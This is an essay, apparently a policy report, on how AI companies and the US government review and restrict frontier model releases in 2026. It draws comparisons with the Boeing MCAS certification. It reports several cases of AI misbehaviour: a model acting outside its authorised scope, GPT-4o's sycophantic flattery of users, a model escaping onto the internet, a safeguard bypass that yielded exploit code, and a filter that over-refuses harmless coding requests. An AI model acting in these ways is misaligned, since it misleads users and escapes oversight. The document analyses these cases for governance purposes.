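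The reviewers may publish criticism of Anthropic as long as they keep its confidential information secret, but their comments may come too late to affect the decision. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for comments within 30 days after they receive it. Their comments might arrive 37 days after the board got the report, and the executives have usually approved the report before the board sees it. Anthropic hopes that in future these reviews will be finished before the board's own review, but doesn't yet require it.

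Employees can raise objections too. At least 200 of them must receive the full Risk Report, and the rest of the regular staff get a version with minimal redactions. Before July, all regular staff were entitled to the full text. Anyone who suspects a breach of the policy can report it anonymously, and a board member can receive complaints about the officer. These channels help more when an executive breaks a rule than when an employee thinks the executives followed every rule but still made a bad decision.

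Internal use gets weaker public scrutiny than release. Anthropic can publish its analysis up to 30 days after it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, and staff may have been using the model for weeks by then. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the company's review before that point. It also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which may be useful as advice but is hardly independent, since Claude is Anthropic's own model.

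In November 2026, Anthropic may have crossed the most important threshold in the policy. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written article on a Swedish news site, relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic announced just before its stock market debut that it had activated part of the policy. The article also reports that CASRAI, a research administration organisation, noticed a change in the company's filing with the US financial regulator. Anthropic had earlier written that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for greatly accelerated AI development, but by 10 November it had changed this to "has met".

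If these second-hand reports are right, a heavily redacted Risk Report on such a model must now get an outside review, even if the trust doesn't ask for one. Anthropic must also delay development if it has a clear lead over its competitors and can't make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. Even at this threshold, the board and the trust gain a veto only if the executives rely heavily on comparisons with rivals.

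### Two decisions about Astra

Two decisions OpenAI made in 2026 show how much outsiders can learn about these rules in practice. The first was about GPT-6 Astra. In August, OpenAI thought the model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and on 1 September, after more tests, it concluded that the model had. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model at this level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level.

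OpenAI released Astra anyway, but with limits. Axios, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026), reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI therefore combined narrow access with strict refusals, the two controls from the earlier example of a deployment team and a safety team. Because its leadership has authority over both controls, it could set them together and avoid a contest between teams.

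OpenAI presented the classification as the judgement of the whole company. If it followed its framework, the Safety Advisory Group recommended safeguards, the leadership accepted or changed them, and the board's committee chose not to delay the launch. Outsiders cannot check whether these steps took place. Few can repeat the tests either, because they would need access to the abilities that OpenAI withholds from the public.

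The timing makes the process even harder to judge. Two weeks before OpenAI applied its framework to Astra, it was already rewriting the framework and disputing a report that the team responsible for the evidence no longer existed. The classification is fairly believable because it obliged OpenAI to restrict a product it wanted to sell. But it also partly served the company's interests by presenting Astra to customers as extraordinarily capable.

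Four weeks later, OpenAI decided to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), reported that the model sometimes acted outside its authorised scope. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the halt to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers and relays the company's explanation that it had to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. In November, OpenAI gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it had held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

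KTVU and OpenAI both describe this as the company's decision, without naming the person or group that made it. Several explanations fit the same outcome:

- The researchers' evidence went to the Safety Advisory Group, which advised against release, and the leadership agreed.
- The researchers persuaded the executives directly.
- The board's committee delayed the launch, or let the executives know that it would.

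Only the last of these would be evidence that the board's veto works. The other two would show that executives listened this time, but they might not listen if a competitor were about to launch a better model. The executives may have been more cautious than usual because another model had escaped onto the live internet earlier that month.

To check the decision, an outsider would need the test results, the standard that the model failed to meet and the advice that the leadership received, along with the same information for any decision that replaced it. On 17 November, Techkoll reported in a headline that OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra. The delay served its purpose if OpenAI had corrected the unauthorised behaviour by then, but the launch would have looked much the same from outside if the company had lowered its standard instead.

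### What embedded evaluators and the White House accord add

A company can give outsiders better information by letting them work inside it. An embedded evaluator is an independent assessor with access similar to an employee's. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to using embedded evaluators, and Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has since begun working with them.

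Anthropic had also invited METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, to review its internal data and interview its staff. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought help from AI was a large part of the reason.

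That estimate is directly relevant to the threshold for automated AI research in Anthropic's policy. One way to cross the threshold is for overall AI progress to double in speed, with automation as a plausible main cause. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks and uses the previous year as its baseline, whereas the policy concerns overall capabilities and uses progress before AI contributed much to the research. Still, an outside estimate of this kind makes it harder for executives to maintain that they are far from the threshold. The reported change in Anthropic's filing came at around the same time, though there is no evidence that METR's work prompted it.

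Embedded evaluators can therefore influence a decision without having a veto, by establishing facts that bring a company's own rules into force. This works only if the rules attach a consequence to those facts and if the evaluators look in the right place. OpenAI's plans for outside assessment, as Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* describes them, cover four kinds of work:

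- checking the safety case for training, internal use or public release
- testing the most important safeguards
- measuring dangerous capabilities, including a model's ability to improve itself
- investigating serious incidents in which a model acted against its developers' intentions

This covers much more than testing a finished model shortly before launch. But OpenAI and the assessors agree on each request in advance, so the company has a say in what they examine. The work may also take weeks or months. A finding after launch can still lead OpenAI to restrict the model, but by then customers are using it, and delay makes it more likely to stay available.

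In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, and it will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The wait could let evaluators object before internal research use begins, which would be better than an analysis that comes a month later. However, the research will go ahead unless somebody acts on the objection within the 14 days.

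Anthropic has also kept the power to end its longer delay, though its evaluators may have an opinion about its progress on safety. WPXI reports that the company will extend the postponement of its next training run beyond January if it isn't satisfied with that progress.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, extends some of these ideas to more companies. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). Amodei considers its proposals similar to embedded evaluation.

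The accord could help at a company whose directors have no regular way to examine safety evidence. It adds less at OpenAI, where a board committee has been able to delay launches since 2024. An auditor could also check whether executives followed their own procedures, but that wouldn't resolve a case the procedures don't cover, such as a disagreement between Anthropic's chief executive and its safety officer.

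Because the accord is voluntary, it doesn't give the auditor or the government a veto. A board committee has a veto only if the company's rules give it one. Amodei's proposed legislation would give public authorities a veto and make outside testing mandatory. Until a law like that exists, an evaluator who finds a serious danger has to persuade the people who want to release the model, or the few directors who can stop them.

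## Releases that escaped a review, and findings that did not reach the reviewers

OpenAI and Microsoft jointly set up the Deployment Safety Board to review AI systems before release. In 2022, the board heard about a release only afterwards, too late for a veto to be of much use. A year later, people at OpenAI gave conflicting answers about whether a new model had to go before the board.

Much of the evidence comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Former employees and directors testified under oath, so their accounts carry more weight than anonymous quotations in the press. But Musk's lawyers used the testimony to attack OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Musk has a competing AI company. The jury rejected his suit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict doesn't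 settle what happened at the safety board, because Musk's claim was that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission. The judge told the lawyers that the case was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026).

### A partner with its own route to users

In 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of OpenAI's then-unreleased GPT-4 on Bing users in India. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, testified that Microsoft did this before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated the model, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

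Microsoft first denied this. Its spokesman Frank Shaw told the New York Times that the tests in India hadn't involved GPT-4. In June 2024 the Times carried Microsoft's correction, in which Shaw said that Bing had run a small test with results from an early version of the model. He added that the safety board hadn't reviewed the test beforehand but had approved it later. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* places the confirmation after an investigation that the New Yorker published in April 2026. That date looks wrong, because the Times had already carried the correction.

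Other details rest on press reports. According to the New Yorker, as relayed by Madhyamam Online, OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead without clearance. OpenAI's leadership was reportedly unaware of the test at the time, which is odd if OpenAI had already advised against it. Perhaps staff objected to a proposal and nobody told the executives that Microsoft had gone ahead. Or "leadership" may mean the directors of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI. One of them, Tasha McCauley, heard about the test informally after a board meeting in which Altman hadn't mentioned it. Keach Hagey tells much the same story in *The Optimist* (2025), her book about Altman.

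| Body | What it knew about the test | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Everything, since it ran the test | Start or stop the test |
| Deployment Safety Board | It had no chance to review the test beforehand | Refuse approval, if somebody asked for it |
| OpenAI's executives | Unclear | Object to Microsoft, or rely on the companies' contract |
| OpenAI's non-profit board | Nothing, until somebody told one director | Question or dismiss the chief executive |

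Microsoft was supposed to get the safety board's approval, but it already had the model and a search engine to put it in, so it could release the model to users without anyone else's consent. In effect, approval from either company was enough, even though the rule required both. In the earlier example, where each of two bodies catches 80% of unsafe releases, requiring one approval instead of two raises the share of unsafe releases that pass from 4% to 36%.

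OpenAI could have prevented Microsoft from skipping the review by withholding the model until the board approved it, or by agreeing on a penalty for any unreviewed release. Microsoft might have refused such terms, and OpenAI needed Microsoft's computing power. Microsoft seems to have faced very few consequences for skipping the review. The researcher Jacob Hilton described the incident as "kind of completely ignored", according to Madhyamam Online.

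Microsoft's best defence is that the test was small and the board later approved it. Campbell herself testified that the model didn't present a huge risk, but she objected that the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". She has a good point. Late approval also changes the default from not running the test to continuing it, so the board has to persuade people to stop a test that already seems to work.

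### Who decides whether a model needs review

In 2023, a new OpenAI model reached the company's Deployment Safety Board only because one executive checked what another had told her. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, testified that Sam Altman had told her the legal department had decided the model didn't need to go through the board, as Peters (2026) reported in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*. Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who headed the legal department, and his account didn't match Altman's. She testified that she sent the model to the board anyway. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026).

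Murati's testimony therefore conflicts with a more serious accusation by Musk's lawyer Steven Molo, who contended in court that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, the local news site Piedmont Exedra reported. Molo put this to David Schizer, an expert on non-profit governance paid by Musk's side. Schizer replied that a board couldn't accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His answer took Molo's claim as given, so it isn't evidence that the model was released without a review.

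Reports also differ on who identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo. Gizmodo's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* credits the New Yorker, not Murati. According to Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, McCauley also testified that Altman had wrongly claimed legal clearance for GPT-4 Turbo before a launch in India. That article may well have merged two episodes, since Microsoft's test in India took place in 2022 and OpenAI did not announce GPT-4 Turbo until November 2023.

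Altman defended his honesty in general terms. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he testified, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. He may have misunderstood a lawyer's remark, for example about what the contract with Microsoft required. Murati evidently didn't believe that, and the public record can't show who was right.

People could reasonably disagree about whether GPT-4 Turbo was a new model or an update. It was a cheaper version of a model OpenAI had already released, but it had more recent training data and accepted much longer inputs. If executives decide whether a model counts as new, they can keep it from the safety board even without the power to override the board. Courts avoid this problem by deciding for themselves whether they have jurisdiction.

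Even a few unsafe releases that skip review can sharply raise the share that gets out. Suppose again that two bodies must both approve a release and that 4% of the unsafe releases they review get past them. If one unsafe release in ten never reaches either body, 13.6% of all unsafe releases get out. Adding a third body lowers this only to 10.7%, because it can't catch releases that nobody submits for review.

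A better rule would require the safety board to review every model unless the board exempts it in writing. The board would have to look at some trivial updates, though it could exempt whole classes of them in advance. The exemption needs to come directly from the board because second-hand claims are hard to challenge. Murati was senior enough to check the chief executive's word with his top lawyer, but a junior engineer might have gone ahead.

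Hagey reports that in the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one. This account is press reporting rather than testimony. A list of approvals open to every director would have let them check Altman's claim immediately.

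### Why the directors could not act on what they learned

The non-profit board was meant to be the final check on OpenAI's business, and it relied heavily on Altman for information. McCauley testified that the directors "did not have a high degree of confidence at all" in what they were hearing, TechCrunch reported. Toner testified about a "pattern of behavior" that included resistance to the board's oversight, according to Fortune (2026). Murati complained in her deposition that Altman told one person one thing and another person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

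The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 is another example. Shivon Zilis, then a director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis is not a neutral witness, since she works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, but TechCrunch also reported that Altman hadn't informed the board. OpenAI's staff may not have considered ChatGPT a major release, since developers could already use similar models and the company presented it as a research preview. Nobody knew it would become one of the fastest-growing products in history, so a rule that sends only "major" releases to the board might have missed it too.

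The directors' strongest power was to dismiss Altman, which is a drastic way to question a single launch. They dismissed him in November 2023, and TechCrunch lists the test in India among the red flags that led them to do so. Employees sided with Altman, and Microsoft worked to bring him back. Within days the board reversed its decision, and the directors who had opposed him stepped down.

Even some critics of OpenAI's approach to safety wanted Altman to return. *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* reports that Campbell signed a letter calling for his return because she feared that OpenAI's employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Murati also wanted him to stay, because she thought the company might fall apart. Microsoft, which had bypassed the safety board in India, thus also weakened the directors' main power, that of dismissing the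 chief executive, by giving the staff somewhere else to go. Today a committee of OpenAI's board can delay a launch without dismissing anyone.

### Good scores and uneasy testers

In April 2025, OpenAI's decision-makers heard a warning about a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and released it anyway. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account. Outsiders can't check most of it, but the company had little to gain from inventing the mistakes it admits.

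The update made GPT-4o sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had combined several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI suspects that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

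When separate groups approve separate parts of an update, a problem with the combined release can escape review. Suppose three changes each add 2 points to a flattery score, and reviewers accept any score up to 5. Each change passes on its own, but the finished model scores 6, so somebody has to review the version that users will get.

OpenAI's automated tests of the combined version looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users while others kept the old one, and the people who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off but didn't identify sycophancy as the cause. No test used to approve launches measured sycophancy. OpenAI's researchers were already studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on a chatbot, but that research wasn't part of the launch process.

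| Group | What it knew | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Expert testers | The model felt slightly off | Report their impressions |
| Staff running the A/B test | Users seemed to like the update | Report the results |
| Researchers studying emotional reliance | How such problems might arise | Nothing formal, since the launch process didn't include their work |
| Safety reviewers | The model passed their tests | Block the launch if it failed |
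| Those who approved the launch | The good scores and the testers' unease | Launch, delay or cancel |

OpenAI relied on the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call". People often enjoy flattery, so a test of what they like tends to favour a flattering model. The numbers were therefore seriously flawed, even though they looked like stronger evidence than the testers' impressions. OpenAI had also used the same kind of feedback to train the model, so one source of error affected both the model and the test. A larger A/B test would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the same wrong answer.

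The safety reviewers could veto a release, but their tests dealt mainly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide, so a model that told people their bad ideas were brilliant could pass. The testers had noticed that something was wrong, but they had no veto and no agreed way to delay a release based on an impression.

OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions, which was the fastest fix available. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about another 24 hours. The quick withdrawal limited the harm, but users had already been using the model for several days.

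It then changed its approval process in several ways:

- Somebody must explicitly approve the model's behaviour for each launch.
- Problems with personality, reliability or deception can block a launch, as severe safety risks already could.
- Testers' impressions can block a launch even when the A/B test looks good.
- Volunteers may try some updates before general release.
- The company will add tests for sycophancy and announce even small updates.

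The third change is the most important, because it would have given the testers' unease some weight in April. It will also delay some harmless updates, since people can dislike a model merely because it's unfamiliar. That seems acceptable when an update can wait a week. But OpenAI still decides how much unease is enough to delay a launch, and it will feel the most pressure to go ahead when the numbers look best.

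### A change that reached only part of the regulator

During certification of the 737 MAX, Boeing changed a piece of flight-control software after telling the regulator about an earlier version. The aircraft had larger engines than previous 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. The software, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose back down. MCAS was involved in the crashes of a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, which killed 346 people. On each flight, faulty readings from a single sensor caused the software to push the nose down repeatedly.

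Two parts of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) needed to understand this software. Its certification staff judged whether the aircraft met safety standards, and its Aircraft Evaluation Group decided how much training pilots would need. In Boeing's original design, MCAS acted only at high speed in extreme manoeuvres and moved the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees. After flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and allowed it to move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees each time.

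In a 2020 timeline of the certification, the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation traced who had known about the change. The FAA's flight test staff knew about the new version, but key certification engineers and the people responsible for pilot training told the inspector general that they hadn't, so who knew didn't depend only on which of the two parts of the FAA they worked in.

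| Group | What it knew about the 2016 change | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's engineers | They designed it | Alter the software |
| FAA flight test staff | They knew about it | Alert their colleagues |
| Key FAA certification engineers | They said they were unaware of it | Demand more analysis or withhold approval |
| FAA Aircraft Evaluation Group | It was unaware of it | Require training and a description in the manual |
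| Most airline pilots | They didn't know that MCAS existed | Switch off the stabiliser motor, if they recognised the fault in time |

In March 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX asked the Evaluation Group to let the company leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. He argued that the software would act only far outside normal flight, and the group agreed. That November, after a session in a simulator, he told a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". In a 2021 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the Evaluation Group about MCAS. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022. His lawyers had argued that Boeing's engineers withheld information from him and that the company was using him as a scapegoat.

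Whichever version is right, the Evaluation Group learned about the software from a few people at Boeing who dealt with pilot training, while others at Boeing dealt with certification and flight tests. Nobody reliably compared what the different parts of the FAA had heard. There was no rule that a change must reach every group that had relied on the earlier description, even if the company thinks only one of them will care.

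In 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and several foreign aviation authorities, found a similar weakness in the documents that Boeing submitted. They didn't evaluate MCAS as one complete function, so FAA staff had to piece it together from scattered descriptions. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's own tests had checked how pilots responded when MCAS wrongly moved the stabiliser, but hadn't simulated the several other alarms that a failed sensor would set off at the same time.

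Boeing also had a financial reason to play down the change. The US House Transportation Committee reported in 2020 that the company had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. The committee also found notes from a 2013 Boeing meeting where staff worried that describing MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and training. They considered describing it as part of an older system instead. OpenAI faced a similar question with GPT-4 Turbo, and in both cases the company that wanted less review was the first to decide what counted as new.

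After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a correction there could be about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first. When the FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, MCAS compared two sensors and could act only once each time it detected a problem, and pilots had to train in a simulator. In December, Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that move the flight controls without a command from the pilot.

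AI developers change their products much more often than Boeing changes a flight-control system. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Suppose each update has a 5% chance of altering something one approval body relied on, without that body hearing about it. The chance that its approval no longer fits the model is then about 23% after five updates and 64% after twenty.

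A full review of every update would deal with this but could lead to the repeated rounds of approval described earlier. It would take less work for each body to list the facts its approval depends on, and for the developer to report any change to them. For MCAS, the list would have included the speeds at which it could act and the limit of 0.6 degrees. Boeing's engineers set both, so they would almost certainly have known they were changing them. However, a developer may not notice when training changes a language model's behaviour. Before April 2025, a list for GPT-4o might well have left out sycophancy, because none of the tests for approving a launch measured it.

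## How United States agencies acted on the same models in 2026

The FAA staff who missed the change to MCAS at least worked for a single regulator. In 2026, several US federal bodies with different aims tried to control who could use the same few AI models, and they disagreed about who should test those models.

| Body | Main aim | Lever |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, through its export bureau | Keep sensitive technology away from hostile countries | Export licences |
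| Commerce Department's AI testing centre | Measure what models can do and promote voluntary standards | Test results, but no power to refuse |
| National Cyber Director | Protect government and private computer systems | Advice to the president, and influence over who tests models |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Identify models capable of serious hacking | Classified tests, and the decision on what counts as a covered model |
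| Defense Department | Use AI for any lawful military purpose | Contracts and purchasing bans |
| White House | Keep the US ahead in AI while limiting security risks | Executive orders, appointments and requests to companies |

Export licensing is the only one of these measures that can legally keep a model from members of the public, and it applies only to foreign users. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, can stop purchases for its own work but can't stop anyone else from using a model. A White House request has no legal force, though a company may find it hard to refuse.

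### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals with "covered frontier models", meaning models whose hacking abilities exceed a threshold. Officials had 60 days to set that threshold, until 1 August according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A model that could help somebody make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order.

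The Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) must together create a classified process for testing what models can do in cyberattacks. The NSA's director determines what counts as a covered model, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The order's wording leaves unclear whether the director only sets the threshold or also rules on each model. Commerce has a smaller role. The three departments consult it through the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the parent body of Commerce's testing centre, but the order doesn't mention the centre.

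Developers who take part can ask whether a model in development counts as covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early. The government's access comes before release to those partners, so the public may wait longer than 30 days.

CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that an earlier draft set the period at 90 days. David Sacks, a technology investor who advised Trump on AI, called the cut "a game changer" because developers could now comply without delaying their releases. He also understood the order to apply only to models with a big jump in hacking ability, not to every new version. The order's text contains no such limit, so whether he is right depends on where the NSA sets the threshold.

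The order gives nobody a veto. It rules out using its testing provisions as authority for a mandatory licence, and developers can decline to take part. Even if testers find something alarming during the 30 days, the release goes ahead by default. But the order leaves every department's existing legal powers intact, including Commerce's power over exports, and the government turned to export controls only ten days later.

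### The Fable 5 shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that use its models to defend computer systems.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
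| 12 June | The government bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic shuts them off for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Officials never published a full explanation of the June order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* describes a general worry in Washington that military intelligence users in China or Russia could misuse advanced models. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the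 model had identified several software flaws and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit the flaw.

The government had a reasonable case for acting quickly. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared the same underlying model, so it was mainly the safeguards that kept Mythos 5's hacking abilities from the public. Within three days of the launch, officials knew that somebody had got past those safeguards, and they couldn't be sure how far the weakness went. Waiting risked irreversible harm, such as an attack on a power grid, whereas the company could restore access if the alarm proved false.

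Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow. The technique essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read code and fix any flaws, which is routine work for people who defend software. When Anthropic later tried the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. The company also argued that no developer can yet make a model that nobody can trick, so recalling a model over every narrow bypass would stop nearly all new releases. It complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence, but repeated that government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent law.

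Anthropic had a commercial interest in its product, and its tests covered only what the technique had produced so far, while the government had reason to worry about what else it might produce. But the first days of the shutdown are easier to justify than the last ones. By the evening of 12 June, Anthropic had found that another company's public model, GPT-5.5, could do what the report described. Government testers could presumably have checked that within a few days.

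Anthropic reports that researchers at the Commerce testing centre eventually tested both the old and new versions of the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, it supports the company's view that Fable 5 was well protected from the start. The centre published nothing on the subject because White House officials had told it to stop issuing reports.

The interruption did lead Anthropic to train a new safety filter, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model. The filter also stops more harmless requests, especially when people are writing or correcting code. Users bear most of that burden, rather than the Commerce Department or Anthropic's security staff, as with the accumulated conditions described earlier.

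Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported that the controls ended after Commerce reviewed the security concerns. In his letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the company had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on future model releases, and report malicious activity. According to Hindustan Times' *Why the US restricted & then restored Anthropic’s most powerful AI models*, he also reserved the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. No statute requires Anthropic to consult Commerce about its next model, but after that letter, not doing so would be a considerable risk.

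### Why Americans lost access too

The order applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic also cut off its American users because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

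US export rules have long treated showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even in an American office. A factory can comply by checking the papers of a few hundred engineers. The operator of a public chatbot usually has a user's email address, payment card and rough location, none of which establishes nationality. Location is unreliable because foreigners study in the US and Americans travel abroad.

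Suppose a service has 100 million users, 60 million of them foreign nationals, and its developer builds a nationality check overnight that is right 99% of the time. The check would still let in 600,000 foreign nationals. Each could count as a violation, and civil penalties under US export law don't depend on intent. The check would also turn away 400,000 Americans, but the company wouldn't be fined for that, so its safest course is to shut out everyone.

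Companies could prepare for the next order by collecting proof of nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need such controls. An order could then be applied more precisely, but millions of people would have to show a passport to use a chatbot.

The shutdown also worked against another federal aim. Under Executive Order 14409, Homeland Security was supposed to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber defence tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Ten days after Trump signed it, the export order took Mythos 5 away from organisations that were using it for defence. Mythos 5 wasn't formally a covered model, because the NSA had not yet set its threshold, but it was clearly the kind of model Executive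 Order 14409 was meant to cover. Mundell advised pairing each policy lever with the target it affects most, but here a nationality rule that nobody could enforce overnight had a large effect on domestic defenders the government wanted to help.

Officials took a better approach on 26 June, when they let a list of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze* quotes a letter, obtained by CNBC, in which Lutnick said he was satisfied that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for these partners. Vetting a few organisations is much easier than checking millions of individuals. If the original order had exempted existing American partners, or allowed a week to identify users, the defenders might have kept their access throughout. IBTimes UK also reports that investors feared the freeze would give Chinese competitors time to catch up, which would have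 defeated part of its purpose.

### GPT-5.6 and the force of a request

In late June, with Fable 5 still offline, OpenAI disclosed that it had delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. Only a small group of vetted partners could use the model at first. Sam Altman accepted the testing but wrote that he didn't "like the idea of the government picking the customers". The limited release lasted two weeks, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026).

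OpenAI received no export order, and Executive Order 14409 created no duty to wait. According to De Mooy, companies probably calculated that resisting would hurt them more than complying. The treatment of Fable 5 must have made that calculation easier, because a developer that had just seen government action against a competitor lead to a worldwide shutdown would hardly want to risk the consequences of refusing. An unenforceable request can therefore work like a veto if the same government has another power over developers that it has recently used.

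By mid-July the practice seemed to be spreading. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report reposted by ChinaTechNews, quotes two people familiar with the matter as saying that the administration was choosing which companies and agencies could use the newest models. Developers had previously made that choice. A White House official responded that the administration doesn't approve private companies' releases.

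That denial is hard to reconcile with what Lutnick had written two weeks earlier. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes him as saying that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Both statements could be literally true, because Commerce had formal controls to lift on Fable 5, whereas GPT-5.6 needed no licence, so there was nothing to formally approve. The difference didn't matter much to OpenAI's customers, who were waiting for the model either way.

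The difference between an order and a request matters more to a company that wants to object. An export order has terms that lawyers can read and, at least in principle, challenge, while a request may have no written conditions or end date. Officials can drop a request in a day and the company keeps their goodwill, but the informality makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the delay was justified.

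### The Defense Department's ban and two courts

The government restricted Fable 5 because its limits seemed too easy to get around. The Defense Department had nearly the opposite complaint in a dispute with Anthropic that had begun months earlier. It acted because Anthropic refused to remove limits from Claude.

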